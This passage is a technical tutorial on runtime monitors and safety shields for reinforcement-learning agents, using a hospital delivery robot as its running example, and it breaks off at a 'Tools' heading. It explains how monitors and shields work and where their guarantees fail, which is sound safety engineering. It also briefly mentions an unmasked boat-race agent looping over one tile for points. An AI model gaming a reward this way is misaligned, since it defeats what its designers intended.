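One example comes from C++ programs, in which a thread may start before the program has initialised the resources it needs. The rule ¬spawn U init means that no thread starts until initialisation is complete. The verdict is "undecided" until one of these events happens. It then becomes "violated" if a thread starts first, or "satisfied" if initialisation is completed first, whatever happens later. A monitor with only two verdicts would have to report "violated" or "satisfied" while it waits, and either would mislead the operator.

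For rules of the form "always", such as H1, H2 and S2, the monitor never reports "satisfied" during an open-ended run, because the robot could still break the rule at the next step. Until a breach occurs, the monitor reports "undecided", which staff should read as "no breach so far". If the trace is finite, the monitor can replace "undecided" with "satisfied" when the shift ends.

"Undecided" can also mean that the monitor will never reach "satisfied" or "violated". Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace *ugly* if no continuation of it leads to either verdict, and a formula *monitorable* if it has no ugly traces. They tested their method on the 97 usable LTL formulas in a public collection of specifications. For 43 of them, the monitor had a single state and always returned "undecided". The delivery rule without a deadline would have the same kind of monitor, since a future request could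 always go unmet and a late parcel could always still arrive.

All safety properties are monitorable, and so are some other formulas, such as ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p. A monitor can report this formula as satisfied when r occurs, if p or q has held until then, and as violated when a step has none of p, q and r. But it reports "undecided" throughout both an endless run of p, which satisfies the formula, and an endless run of q, which violates it. For a safety property, an endless trace with no reported violation satisfies the property.

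This kind of monitor gives its verdict as early as the labels allow. However, it accounts for every sequence of labels, including ones the robot could never produce, so S1 stays undecided even when the robot is too far from the ward to deliver in time.

### Updating stored bits

Past-time formulas have the simplest monitors. The program evaluates the formula from its smallest parts upward at each step and keeps one bit for each temporal operator. For Y φ, the bit is the value of φ at the previous step. "Since" can cover an unlimited stretch of history and still needs only one bit, thanks to the identity

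(φ since ψ) now = ψ now, or (φ now and (φ since ψ) at the previous step).

Suppose the hospital adds a rule that after a fire alarm, the robot may enter the corridor only once staff have given a reset: G (enter → (¬alarm since reset)). The monitor sets its bit to 1 at a reset and to 0 at an alarm, and otherwise leaves it unchanged, no matter how long ago the alarm was.

In *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, Havelund and Roşu give an algorithm that generates monitors from past-time formulas. A monitor's running time grows linearly with the length of the trace, with a constant factor that depends on the size of the formula.

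H1 contains one past operator, so it needs one bit, which starts at 0. Suppose the corridor readings at times 0 to 4 are occupied, clear, occupied, clear, clear.

| Time | Reading | Stored bit (clear at the previous step) | Does H1 permit entry? | New bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Occupied | 0 | No | 0 |
| 1 | Clear | 0 | No | 1 |
| 2 | Occupied | 1 | No | 0 |
| 3 | Clear | 0 | No | 1 |
| 4 | Clear | 1 | Yes | 1 |

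H1 first permits entry at time 4. At times 1 and 3 the corridor is clear, but the previous reading was not. At time 2 the previous reading was clear, but the corridor is not. If the agent proposes to enter at time 3, the formula inside G is false, so the verdict is "violated" before the robot has moved.

### Rewriting the formula

Future-time formulas need another method, because their truth depends on labels that have not arrived yet. One option is to rewrite the formula after each step into whatever the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. This technique is known as *formula progression*, and it has a rule for each operator:

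- A proposition becomes "true" or "false", according to the current label.
- X φ becomes φ.
- G φ becomes (φ rewritten) ∧ G φ.
- F φ becomes (φ rewritten) ∨ F φ.
- φ U ψ becomes (ψ rewritten) ∨ ((φ rewritten) ∧ φ U ψ).

The program then simplifies the result. If only "true" or "false" is left, it has its verdict.

Suppose a request arrives at time 0 and the robot does not deliver. Let R be the full formula S1, G (request → F≤6 delivered).

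| Time | Label | What the rest of the trace must satisfy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | request | R ∧ F≤5 delivered | Undecided |
| 1 | – | R ∧ F≤4 delivered | Undecided |
| 2 | – | R ∧ F≤3 delivered | Undecided |
| 3 | – | R ∧ F≤2 delivered | Undecided |
| 4 | – | R ∧ F≤1 delivered | Undecided |
| 5 | – | R ∧ delivered | Undecided |
| 6 | – | false | Violated |

The monitor reports the violation at time 6, when the seventh label arrives without *delivered*. If the robot had delivered at time 4, the second part would have become "true", leaving only R for the next request.

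Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024) proved in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* that formula progression is sound and complete, up to finite traces, for a semantics with these three verdicts. They checked their definitions and proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

A monitor can miss a violation if its simplification step is too weak. Bauer and colleagues discuss the formula G (p ∨ F false), which means the same as G p because "false" can never become true. After a step without p, the rewriting rules leave F false in the formula and reproduce it at every later step. A program that only simplifies ∧ and ∨ will therefore report "undecided" forever, although the rule is already broken. To catch every such case, the program would have to test at each step whether any trace can still satisfy the remaining formula, which is a hard problem for LTL in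 general (PSPACE-complete). Few people would write this formula by hand, but a tool that combines rules automatically might produce it.

### Compiling to a finite automaton

The third method builds a finite automaton before the run. The automaton has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and label, so at runtime the monitor only looks up one entry per step. For H1, the automaton has three states. It starts in "last occupied" because there is no earlier clear reading.

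| Monitor state | Clear, no entry | Clear, entry | Occupied, no entry | Occupied, entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last occupied | Last clear | Violated | Last occupied | Violated |
| Last clear | Last clear | Last clear | Last occupied | Violated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The first two states are the two values of the stored bit. On the five readings above, with no attempt to enter before time 4, the automaton passes through "last occupied", "last clear", "last occupied" and "last clear". An entry at time 4 leaves it in "last clear".

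For an arbitrary LTL formula, Bauer and colleagues build the automaton as follows.

1. Translate the formula φ into a Büchi automaton, a state machine that reads infinite traces and accepts a trace if some run through the machine visits an accepting state infinitely often. Do the same for ¬φ. These machines are nondeterministic, meaning that one state and label can lead to several next states.
2. For each state of both machines, test whether the machine accepts any infinite trace from there. Mark the state if it does.
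3. Use the marked states to judge finite traces. If a finite trace can't lead to any marked state in the machine for φ, no continuation satisfies φ, and the verdict is "violated". If it can't lead to any in the machine for ¬φ, the verdict is "satisfied".
4. Make both machines deterministic by tracking the set of all states that each could be in.
5. Run the two side by side as one machine, label each combined state with its verdict, and merge states that behave alike.

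For the rule about threads, this gives four combined states. Merging two of them leaves three, one for each verdict. The resulting monitor has the fewest states of any deterministic monitor for the same formula.

Once such a monitor has reported "violated", it stays in that state. This suits a hard rule, because somebody should stop the robot after the first violation. For S1 and S2, the hospital also wants to know about the second late delivery. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, detect repeated breaches by resetting the automaton after each one. If the rule requires something by a deadline, as S1 does, the automaton returns to its initial state. If the rule requires a condition to hold continuously until a deadline, the automaton stays in the state it was in before the breach and can count another breach at the next step.

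The reset can make the monitor miss a breach when requests overlap. Suppose requests arrive at times 0 and 3 and the robot delivers nothing. The monitor reports the first breach at time 6 and returns to its initial state, in which no request is open. It therefore never reports the second breach, which occurs at time 9. Running a separate copy of the monitor for each request would avoid this.

### What monitors cost

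Translating an LTL formula of length n into a Büchi automaton can produce a number of states exponential in n, and making the automaton deterministic can add a second exponential, for a worst case on the order of 2^(2^n) states. Bauer and colleagues cite a proof that some formulas force this kind of growth in any deterministic monitor. LTLf has the same doubly exponential worst case, even though its automata read only finite traces.

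A small example shows where the two exponentials come from. Suppose the robot scans one parcel at each step, and five propositions c₁ to c₅ encode the parcel's type, which gives 2⁵ = 32 types. The rule is that the last type scanned in the shift must have come up earlier too. In LTLf, with *last* as short for ¬X true, this is

F (X true ∧ (c₁ ↔ F (last ∧ c₁)) ∧ … ∧ (c₅ ↔ F (last ∧ c₅))),

where ↔ means "has the same truth value as". The formula grows by one short clause for each extra proposition. But a deterministic automaton can't know which scan will be the last, so it has to remember the whole set of types scanned so far. With 32 types there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, such sets. A sixth proposition raises the number to 2⁶⁴.

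Past-time formulas avoid one of the exponentials. A formula with m past operators needs m stored bits, so at most about 2^m states. De Giacomo and colleagues (2020), in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, point out that past-only formulas have the same expressive power as LTLf and give exponentially smaller automata in the worst case. Translating between the two takes a lot of computation, so the designer has to write the rule in past form from the start. This is a drawback for the parcel rule, which in past form has to list the 32 types one by one because a past-time formula has no short way to compare the present scan with an earlier one.

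In the same example, the monitor can be small even though the automaton is huge, because a program can remember a set of types with one bit per type, or 32 bits in all. The 4.3 billion states are a problem only if somebody has to write them all out, for instance to plan ahead over them. Bauer and colleagues use a related trick in their implementation, storing the nondeterministic machines and working out the set of possible states during the run, which avoids the second exponential blowup.

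Monitors for common rules rarely come near the worst-case size. Of the 97 formulas in the test by Bauer and colleagues, 54 gave useful monitors, and the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula. These rules are mostly short and follow a few patterns, such as "P must always follow Q" or "P must hold between Q and R". The robot's rules are similar. S2 and H2 each need two states, "no breach so far" and "violated", and H1 needs three.

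The monitor for S1 needs eight states: one for "no open request", six for a request that has been open for 0 to 5 steps, and one for "violated". The number is low because one delivery settles all open requests, so the monitor only has to track the oldest. If the hospital required a delivery *exactly* six steps after each request, the monitor would have to record which of the last six steps had a request, which takes 2⁶ = 64 states, plus one for "violated". With a window of 60 steps, the "within" version needs 62 states and the "exactly" version needs more than 10¹⁸.

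Monitors grow even larger when the order of events is uncertain. If two robots keep separate logs, for example, it may be unclear which of two unrelated events came first. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (Leucker, 2025) extends the three verdicts to this case, using a form of LTL that ignores the order of independent events. The monitor gives the same verdict for every order in which the logs could be merged. Its size is non-elementary in the nesting depth of "until" operators, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds it.

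### The product state

At both time 3 and time 4 in the example for H1, the robot is at the depot with a full battery and the corridor is clear. The environment is in the same state both times, but H1 forbids entry at time 3 and permits it at time 4. An agent or shield that considers only the environment state can't tell the two situations apart.

The *product state* solves this by pairing the environment state s with the monitor's state q. At time 3 the pair is (depot, full battery, clear; last occupied), and at time 4 it is (depot, full battery, clear; last clear). The monitor state holds exactly the part of the history that the rule needs. A new MDP over these pairs has the transition probabilities

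P′((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s, a)), and 0 otherwise,

where δ is the automaton's transition table and L the labelling function. The environment moves as before, and the monitor follows the label. Neufeld and colleagues use this form, in which the label includes the action. Goodall and colleagues label states only, so their monitor reads the label of the new state s′ instead, and it reads the label of the initial state before the run begins. H1 needs the first form, since it concerns a proposed action.

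Temporal goals can require a policy with memory, which the product state provides. A policy that chooses its action from the product state alone can do as well as one that remembers the whole trace, because the monitor state q already contains everything in the past that matters to the rule. The environment state may also need extra information for rewards, but the rules require only the monitor states.

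With several rules, each state of the product includes one state from each rule's monitor, so the monitors' state counts multiply. Excluding the "violated" states, H1 has 2 states, S1 has 7, and H2 and S2 have 1 each, which makes 14 combinations. The robot has 7 possible places (depot, ward, one point in the corridor and four on the detour), 11 charge levels and 2 corridor readings, which makes 154 environment states if the model leaves out the parcel. The product then has at most 154 × 14 = 2,156 states, which a computer can list instantly. Ten more rules with three states each would multiply this by 59,049.

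In the product, the robot breaks a hard rule when it reaches a state whose monitor part is "violated". Goodall and colleagues use this to reduce enforcing a safety rule to a reachability problem: checking whether the robot can still avoid every such state after taking a given action in a given product state.

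## Deciding whether a proposed action may go ahead

The simplest check tests only the next state and blocks an action if that state breaks a hard rule. Suppose the robot is at the depot with 8 units of charge, the corridor is busy, and the agent proposes the detour. After one move the robot has 7 units, so H2 holds and the action passes. Every later move passes too, and the robot reaches the ward with 3 units. If the corridor is still busy, the only way home takes 5 moves, but the battery runs out after 3. The robot should not have left the depot, but a one-step test can't detect this when the robot is about to leave.

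### Working backward from the breach

A shield needs the safe set, which contains the states from which the agent can keep every hard constraint whatever the environment does. Computing this set means solving a game in which the agent picks an action and an opponent then picks the worst outcome the model allows. In the hospital, the opponent decides at each step whether anyone is in the corridor. A plan that works against this opponent works whatever real visitors do.

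If we assume that the robot finishes every route it starts and waits only at the depot or the ward, we can calculate the thresholds by working backward from the charger.

| Situation | Least charge | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| On the detour towards the depot, k moves to go | k | The last move may use the last unit, since H2 allows 0 at the charger |
| At the ward | 5 | The corridor may stay busy, so the robot must be able to take the detour |
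| Leaving the depot by the corridor | 7 | 2 moves, then 5 units at the ward |
| Leaving the depot by the detour | 10 | 5 moves, then 5 units at the ward |

The one exception is when the robot is at the ward and the corridor is clear now and was clear at the previous step. H1 then permits entry at once, and 2 units are enough. The robot can't count on this when it leaves the depot, because the opponent chooses the readings the robot will find on arrival.

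With 8 units, the robot may therefore leave by the corridor but not by the detour. If the corridor stays busy, the robot must charge for 2 steps before taking the detour to guarantee H2, so it delivers at step 7, one step too late for S1.

The general procedure works on product states. Let W₀ be the set of product states in which no monitor for a hard rule has reached "violated". Then repeat

Wₖ₊₁ = { x ∈ Wₖ : for some action a, every next state the environment can produce lies in Wₖ }

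until a round removes nothing. The set that remains, W, is the safe set. The number of states is finite and each round removes at least one, so the procedure must stop. In a safe state x, the shield allows

Allowed(x) = { a : every next state the environment can produce lies in W }.

For the robot, round 1 removes the state "at the ward with 1 unit, entry not permitted", because every action there could empty the battery. Round 2 removes the same state with 2 units, because taking the detour or waiting now leads to a removed state. Rounds 3 and 4 remove it with 3 and 4 units. The next rounds remove states further back along the outward routes. Round 7 removes "first point of the detour, heading for the ward, 7 units", which the robot with 8 units would have reached after one move. Round 8 removes the same point with 8 units, and round 9 removes nothing.

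This model has to record the robot's direction of travel, so the five points along the routes count twice. That makes 12 places, 11 charge levels and 2 corridor readings, or 264 environment states, and H1's two monitor states double this to 528. According to *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), the computation needed to build and solve such a game is proportional to the number of states. That number grows quickly as robots are added, and two robots in one model would need about 528², or 279,000 states. ElSayed-Aly, Ehlers and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, therefore split the joint state space among several shields, each responsible for a subset of the agents at any step. This scaled to more agents than a single central shield did.

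*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) applies the same pruning to a simulated aircraft flying at several times the speed of sound. An action passes the one-step test if the next state respects limits on heating, load, air pressure and speed. Some actions that pass still lead to states with no way out, so the method removes those states until none are left. The model has about 10,000 states before pruning and 20 actions (combinations of five angles of attack and four throttle settings). Each state stands for a range of altitudes, speeds, flight angles and masses, and Rastgoftar computes the transitions from one representative point in each range. The guarantee therefore covers only the simplified model, since an aircraft near the edge of a range may behave differently from the representative point.

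In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, the agent also wins if the environment does something that the model excludes, because a shield only has to work in environments that fit its model. If the robot's ageing battery loses 2 units in one step, the robot wins the game, but the guarantee on H2 no longer holds.

### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A *pre-shield* gives the agent the list Allowed(x) to choose from, while a *post-shield* replaces any proposed action outside that list. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) points out that both are computed from the same strategy, the one that permits every action compatible with winning the game, whenever such a strategy exists. It exists for the game above, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proves that a post-shield built from it interferes only when necessary, because any action it blocks could lead to a state outside W, from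 which the environment can force a breach.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026) write in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that a pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of permitted actions. A post-shield works with any algorithm, but replacing the agent's actions may distort what it learns.

A post-shield also needs a rule for choosing the replacement action. Pranger and Könighofer list three options: a fixed safe action such as braking, the available action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the agent values most. The fixed action is the simplest, but it has to be safe wherever the shield might use it. "Wait" is a natural choice for the robot and is always safe at the depot. It is unsafe at the ward with 5 units, because one step later the robot can no longer get home by the detour. A post-shield with "wait" as its only replacement could therefore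 cause a breach there.

The robot's safest option can also differ from its most useful one. Suppose it has 8 units at the depot, H1 permits entry to the corridor, and the agent proposes the detour. A shield could safely replace the detour with "wait", which charges the battery, or "enter the corridor", which delivers the parcel. A pre-shield leaves this choice to the agent, as does the set-valued post-shield in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, which returns all the permitted alternatives.

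### One past-time formula per action

Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Pure-Past Action Masking*, propose a cheaper way to build the list of permitted actions. The designers write one past-time formula φₐ for each action a, and the agent may take a only if φₐ is true of the history so far. The program needs no game and no model of the environment. For the robot, the masks would be:

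| Action | Formula |
|---|---|
| Enter the corridor | clear ∧ Y clear ∧ ((depot ∧ b ≥ 7) ∨ (ward ∧ b ≥ 2)) |
| Start the detour | (depot ∧ b ≥ 10) ∨ (ward ∧ b ≥ 5) |
| Wait | depot ∨ (ward ∧ b ≥ 6) |

The part about H1 is a direct copy of the rule, but the numbers for H2 come from the backward computation, which somebody has to do before writing the masks. Varricchione and colleagues recommend masks when the rules correspond closely to particular actions, or when no model is available. H1 fits that description well, but H2 does not.

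Their main example is a water tank that Alshiekh and colleagues introduced. The tank holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, and when the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. The tank must never run empty or fill up, and each valve setting must last at least 3 seconds to limit wear. As a rule about the future, this takes four clauses:

G (level > 0) ∧ G (level < 100)
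∧ G ((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G ((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)).

The masks are

φ_open = level ≤ 93 ∧ (close → (Y close ∧ YY close)),
φ_close = level ≥ 4 ∧ (open → (Y open ∧ YY open)).

The numbers 93 and 4 again come from looking ahead. Opening the valve commits the agent to keeping it open for 3 seconds, in which the level can rise by 6 litres, from 93 to 99. Closing it commits the agent to keeping it closed for 3 seconds, in which the level can fall by 3 litres, from 4 to 1.

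Read literally, these masks can leave the agent with no permitted action. Suppose the valve opens at 93 litres and the level rises to 95 in the first second. φ_open is now false because the level is above 93, and φ_close is false because the valve has been open for only one second. To fix this, the limit of 93 should apply only when the valve changes from closed to open, with a limit of 97 while it stays open. Likewise, the limit of 4 should apply only when the valve changes from open to closed, with a limit of 2 while it stays closed. Solving the game would have caught this mistake, which is easy to make when calculating the limits by hand.

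The flaw also matters for the main theorem, which assumes that every history leaves at least one action available. Under that assumption, Varricchione and colleagues prove that masking never rules out the best policy that satisfies the constraints.

1. Let v record which subformulas of the masks are true at the current step. As in any past-time monitor, the next v depends only on the present one and the next label.
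2. Since v includes the truth value of each φₐ, it determines which actions the masks permit.
3. Pair v with the agent's state s to form a product MDP, and remove the forbidden actions from each pair (s, v). Rewards and transition probabilities stay as they were.
4. Any policy that uses the whole history and obeys the masks is also possible in this product. Like every MDP with ordinary rewards, the product has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state (s, v).

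The robot's masks meet the assumption because waiting is always possible at the depot, the detour is possible at the ward with 5 units or more, and a robot that obeys the masks never arrives at the ward with fewer than 5. "Best" means best among the policies that the masks permit. If the designers had set the limit for the corridor at 9 instead of 7, the theorem would still hold, but the robot would waste time charging.

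A second theorem shows that masks are as expressive as shields. For every shield, some set of masks permits exactly the same actions, provided that the masks can use the state of the shield's environment model as well as the observations and past actions. For each state of the rule's automaton, the proof builds a past-time formula that is true exactly when the automaton is in that state. The formula φₐ then lists the situations in which the shield allows action a. Obtaining masks this way still requires building the shield first.

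Shields and masks require very different amounts of computation. Building a shield takes time doubly exponential in the length of the LTL formula and linear in the size of the environment model. Masks with m subformulas add at most m true-or-false features to the agent's state, so the number of states grows by a factor of at most 2^m. Evaluating the masks at each step takes time linear in their length. But m can be large, because the masks can be much longer than the rule they replace. Alechina (2023) warns in the lecture slides *Pure Past Action Masking* that translating a shield's rule into masks can produce very large formulas.

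Varricchione and colleagues tested masks on the party robot task previously used to test restraining bolts. In ten runs of 4,000 episodes, the agent with a restraining bolt broke the rules a median of 164.5 times. The masked agent could not break them, and it learned to complete all four serving tasks sooner. In the boat race, where an unmasked agent goes back and forth over one tile for points, the masks allowed each movement only after certain checkpoints. For example, the boat could move west only if the last checkpoint it had passed was in the south or east. The masked agent reached the maximum score of 100 for sailing the course, and the unmasked one scored 0. These masks nearly specify the course, so the boat race result mainly shows that masks can encode instructions as well as prohibitions.

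### When the model is random, unknown or continuous

The game gives certainty because its model lists everything the environment can do. Designers often lack such a complete model, or find that preparing for the worst case leaves the robot with almost no permitted actions. Several methods offer weaker guarantees for these situations.

| Method | What the designers need | What they get |
|---|---|---|
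| Risk threshold | Exact transition probabilities | A limit on the risk of each single action |
| Violation budget | Samples of each action in each state | A limit on the risk over a whole run, with a stated confidence |
| Barrier function | Equations of motion and bounds on disturbances | The state stays in a chosen region while the filter can find a suitable action |
| Conformal shield | A predictor, and calibration data like the data in use | Each prediction interval contains the true value at a chosen rate |

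#### Risk thresholds

If the probabilities are known, a program can compute the risk of each action. Pranger and Könighofer define it as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · p_min(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′, and p_min(s′) is the probability of an eventual breach if the agent acts as safely as possible from s′ on. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ.

Suppose the robot wants to leave by the corridor with 6 units, one fewer than the game requires. It will reach the ward with 4, too few for the detour, so it must come back through the corridor. It can enter with 4, 3 or 2 units, which gives it three chances to find the corridor clear twice in a row. Four readings matter, counting the one taken just before it arrives. If each is clear with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the probability that no two neighbouring readings are both clear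 is

0.1⁴ + 4 · 0.9 · 0.1³ + 3 · 0.9² · 0.1² = 0.028.

A shield with δ = 0.05 lets the robot go, and one with δ = 0.01 stops it. With δ = 0, the shield allows the same actions as the game, as long as the model gives every possible corridor reading a positive probability. The independence assumption understates the chance of a long blockage, because people who stop to talk in a corridor block it for many steps in a row.

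A threshold on single actions does not limit the total risk. Each departure has a 2.8% risk, which is below the 5% threshold, but over 100 trips the probability of at least one flat battery is 1 − 0.972¹⁰⁰, or about 94%.

Pranger and Könighofer tested thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in a grid world where the agent slips with probability 0.1 on tiles beside lava. Over five runs per setting, both shields kept the number of falls small, while the unshielded agent kept falling into the lava throughout training, even after it had learned to collect a reasonable reward. In a second grid world, where a patrolling character can catch the agent, they treated that character as an opponent and set δ = 0. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal and avoid capture, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid capture reliably.

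Computing every risk in advance becomes impractical for large environments. Könighofer and colleagues describe an alternative that analyses only the next n steps, in the time between two decisions. The analysis has no time limit, so the method suits agents that can safely pause. The robot can pause at the depot, but at the ward each step spent waiting uses charge. A short horizon also brings back the original problem. Leaving by the detour with 8 units empties the battery only at the eighth step, so a shield that analyses 7 steps would allow it.

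#### A violation budget

To limit risk over a whole run, a shield has to track how much risk the agent has already taken. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall) gives strict guarantees that the limit holds when the safety dynamics are known. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to unknown probabilities.

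Their shield adds a *violation budget* y to the product state. This budget is the highest probability of a breach still allowed, and it starts at p, the limit for the whole run. When the agent chooses an action, it also assigns a new budget to every possible next state. Each state's budget must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state, and the expected new budget must not exceed y.

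Take the risky trip with 6 units as a single action, and let p be 5%. With probability 0.028 the trip ends in a breach, which uses a budget of 1. For the other outcome, the new budget y′ must satisfy

0.028 + 0.972 · y′ ≤ 0.05,

so y′ is at most 0.0226. A second trip of the same kind has a risk of 0.028 and no longer fits. The shield can still permit it as part of a random choice, made with a probability of about 80%, because it limits the expected risk of the choice. A hospital may find that hard to explain to its staff.

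To estimate the unknown probabilities, the method samples transitions for each action in each state and computes a confidence interval for the probability of each outcome. It then assumes the worst values within the intervals. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, which they do with a chosen level of confidence, every policy the shield permits keeps the risk of a breach at or below p, during learning and afterwards. Under mild conditions, the shield also permits a policy whose reward is close to that of the best policy that is safe for all probabilities within the intervals.

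Data cannot rule out an outcome just because it never appears. If the battery never lost 2 units in a single step across 10,000 samples, a 95% interval for the probability of such a step still extends to about 0.037%. Over an unlimited run, even so small a probability can make a breach almost certain in the worst case. The designers must therefore know which transitions are possible, or assume a minimum probability for every possible transition.

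Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions each of three tasks: media streaming, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man. They used an overall confidence of 95% and from 10 to 20,000 samples per action and state. The robust shields met the required safety probability whenever the program could construct them. Shields built from the most likely probabilities, without intervals, often fell short when the number of samples was small or moderate, although their rewards were frequently high. With more data, the robust shields earned rewards close to those of a shield built from the exact probabilities. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, far too few to confirm a small risk by counting, so the safety guarantee depends on the proof.

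#### Barrier functions

A program cannot list all the states of a robot arm or an aircraft and remove the unsafe ones, because the states form a continuum. Könighofer and colleagues note in their survey that computing the most permissive safe behaviour for such systems is undecidable in general. Practical methods therefore use a smaller safe set that a formula can describe.

A *barrier function* h gives each state a number that is positive inside the chosen region, zero on its edge and negative outside. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, give a condition for discrete steps that, with this choice of signs, reads

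h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) · h(current state), with η between 0 and 1.

Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people, so h is the distance minus 0.5, and let η = 0.2. At 2.5 metres, h is 2 and may fall to 1.6, so the robot may move 0.4 metres closer in the next step. At 1 metre, h is 0.5, and the robot may move only 0.1 metres closer. The robot may approach less in each step as it nears the limit, and it never crosses it.

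The shield executes the action u that meets the barrier condition and is closest to the agent's proposed action, u_agent. It finds u by minimising ‖u − u_agent‖² subject to that condition. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, this minimisation is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly at every step.

The guarantee holds only if the model of the motion is accurate enough and h always leaves a suitable action within the motors' limits. Kushwaha and Biron name feasibility and deadlock as the open problems for such filters. Feasibility fails if, for example, the robot can't brake hard enough to meet the condition. In a deadlock, the robot has no way forward. It could stop at the required distance from a linen trolley and stay there until its battery is empty, which would break H2.

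#### Moving targets with deadlines

Yüksel and colleagues use barrier functions to enforce STL tasks whose targets move, such as regular visits to a charger mounted on a vehicle. For a single target, their barrier measures spare time:

b = τ − (d + v·τ) / (u − w).

Here τ is the time left, d the distance to the target, v the target's top speed, u the agent's top speed and w the largest disturbance. Suppose the charger is on a cart 20 metres away that can move at 0.3 metres per second. The robot can move at 1 metre per second, disturbances can slow it by up to 0.2 metres per second, and it has 60 seconds left. In the worst case it must cover 20 + 0.3 · 60 = 38 metres at 0.8 metres per second, which takes 47.5 seconds. That leaves 12.5 seconds for it to use as it likes. For several tasks in sequence, the method computes a barrier for each and enforces the one with the least spare time.

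The method assumes that the agent can move in any direction at once, that it can measure the targets' current positions and velocities, and that their top speeds are known. If the speed limit makes the barrier condition impossible to meet, the quadratic program relaxes the condition by an amount ε. Yüksel and colleagues prove that the spare time then never falls below −ε/γ, where γ is a constant in the barrier condition, so the agent may be late, but only by a limited amount. However, the program determines ε during the run, so the hospital cannot use the theorem to find the maximum delay in advance.

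In simulation, an agent had to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps, in episodes of 300 steps. It satisfied this task in 99.56% of cases during learning. The rate fell to 95.2% on a harder task that added two randomly moving targets, each of which the agent had to reach within a set period and stay with for 10 steps. The failures were mainly late arrivals. Arriving late is tolerable for a rule like S1, but a robot that reaches its charger slightly late may already have an empty battery, so the designers would have to set the deadline in H2 early enough to allow for the delay.

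#### Predictions with error bounds

Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, trained an agent to control the throttle of a simulated F-16 fighter aircraft. The STL rule requires the airspeed to stay within a band around the target speed during the last seconds of each run. The shield checks this rule against predicted airspeeds, without a list of states or a barrier function. A linear formula predicts the next airspeed, and conformal prediction uses the formula's past errors to put an interval around each prediction. The shield applies the formula repeatedly to look 6 steps ahead and computes the lowest robustness value within the intervals. It then chooses a throttle setting that keeps this value positive or, if none does, the setting with the highest value.

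The agent was tested alone, with a simpler shield, and with the conformal shield in four scenarios of increasing difficulty, with 20 runs each. All three controllers met the rule in every run of the two easiest scenarios. In the third, the agent alone met it in 90% of runs, compared with 95% with the simpler shield and 100% with the conformal shield. The hardest scenario had a different aerodynamic model, a limited throttle, noise, delays and a sudden change of target speed, and the rates fell to 60%, 75% and 95%, respectively.

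The last figures represent 12, 15 and 19 successes out of 20. The advantage over the unshielded agent is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 15 and 19 could easily be. The simpler shield also did not use the STL rule; it only limited how fast the throttle could change.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than the measured results. Beirami and Islam set the permitted error rate to 0.30, so an interval may miss the true airspeed in 30% of cases. If the errors at the six steps were independent, the probability that all six intervals are correct would be only 0.7⁶, or about 12%. They also calibrated the intervals under normal conditions, but the hardest scenario was designed to differ from those, so the guarantee does not apply there. Widening the intervals to allow for such a change would restore a guarantee, but only for changes up to a size chosen beforehand. The 95%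 is therefore a success rate measured in one simulator, not one that the method guarantees.

### When no shield exists

A worst-case shield exists if the starting state is in the safe set. Otherwise, the environment can force a breach whatever the agent does. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) calls it hopeless to ensure safety from such states and limits its guarantees to runs that start inside the safe set.

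Suppose the hospital made S1 a hard rule alongside H1 and H2. The robot starts at the depot with a full battery, a request arrives, and the corridor stays busy. The robot takes the detour, delivers on time and has 5 units left, so it must start back at once. A second request arrives as it leaves. The robot reaches the depot five steps later with an empty battery. It then needs 10 steps to charge and 5 to travel, but the deadline is 6 steps after the request. Whatever the robot does, it breaks a rule, so no shield can enforce all three.

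This result concerns the worst case, and on most days the corridor would clear and the robot would keep all three rules. The hospital can make S1 soft again, put a charger on the ward, or add an assumption about the environment. For example, assuming that the robot never has to wait more than 2 steps at the ward before H1 permits entry would lower the thresholds from 5, 7 and 10 units to 4, 6 and 9. The guarantee would then hold only as long as visitors' behavior matched that assumption.

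A shield can exist even when the robot cannot do its job. With a battery of 6 units, there is a shield for H1 and H2, but it only ever permits the robot to wait at the depot. Designers should therefore also check that the task is possible within the safe set.

The other methods can fail to produce a shield even when the real system is safe enough. A shield with a violation budget does not exist if the lowest worst-case risk from the starting state is above p, and with few samples, wide intervals can push that risk above p. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues had this problem in a slippery version of Pac-Man and solved it with more samples. Failure to find a barrier function is even weaker evidence that the system is unsafe, because a different formula might have worked. An agent that ends up outside the safe set during a run, for instance after a sensor fault, needs a separate rule for what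 to do.

### Tools

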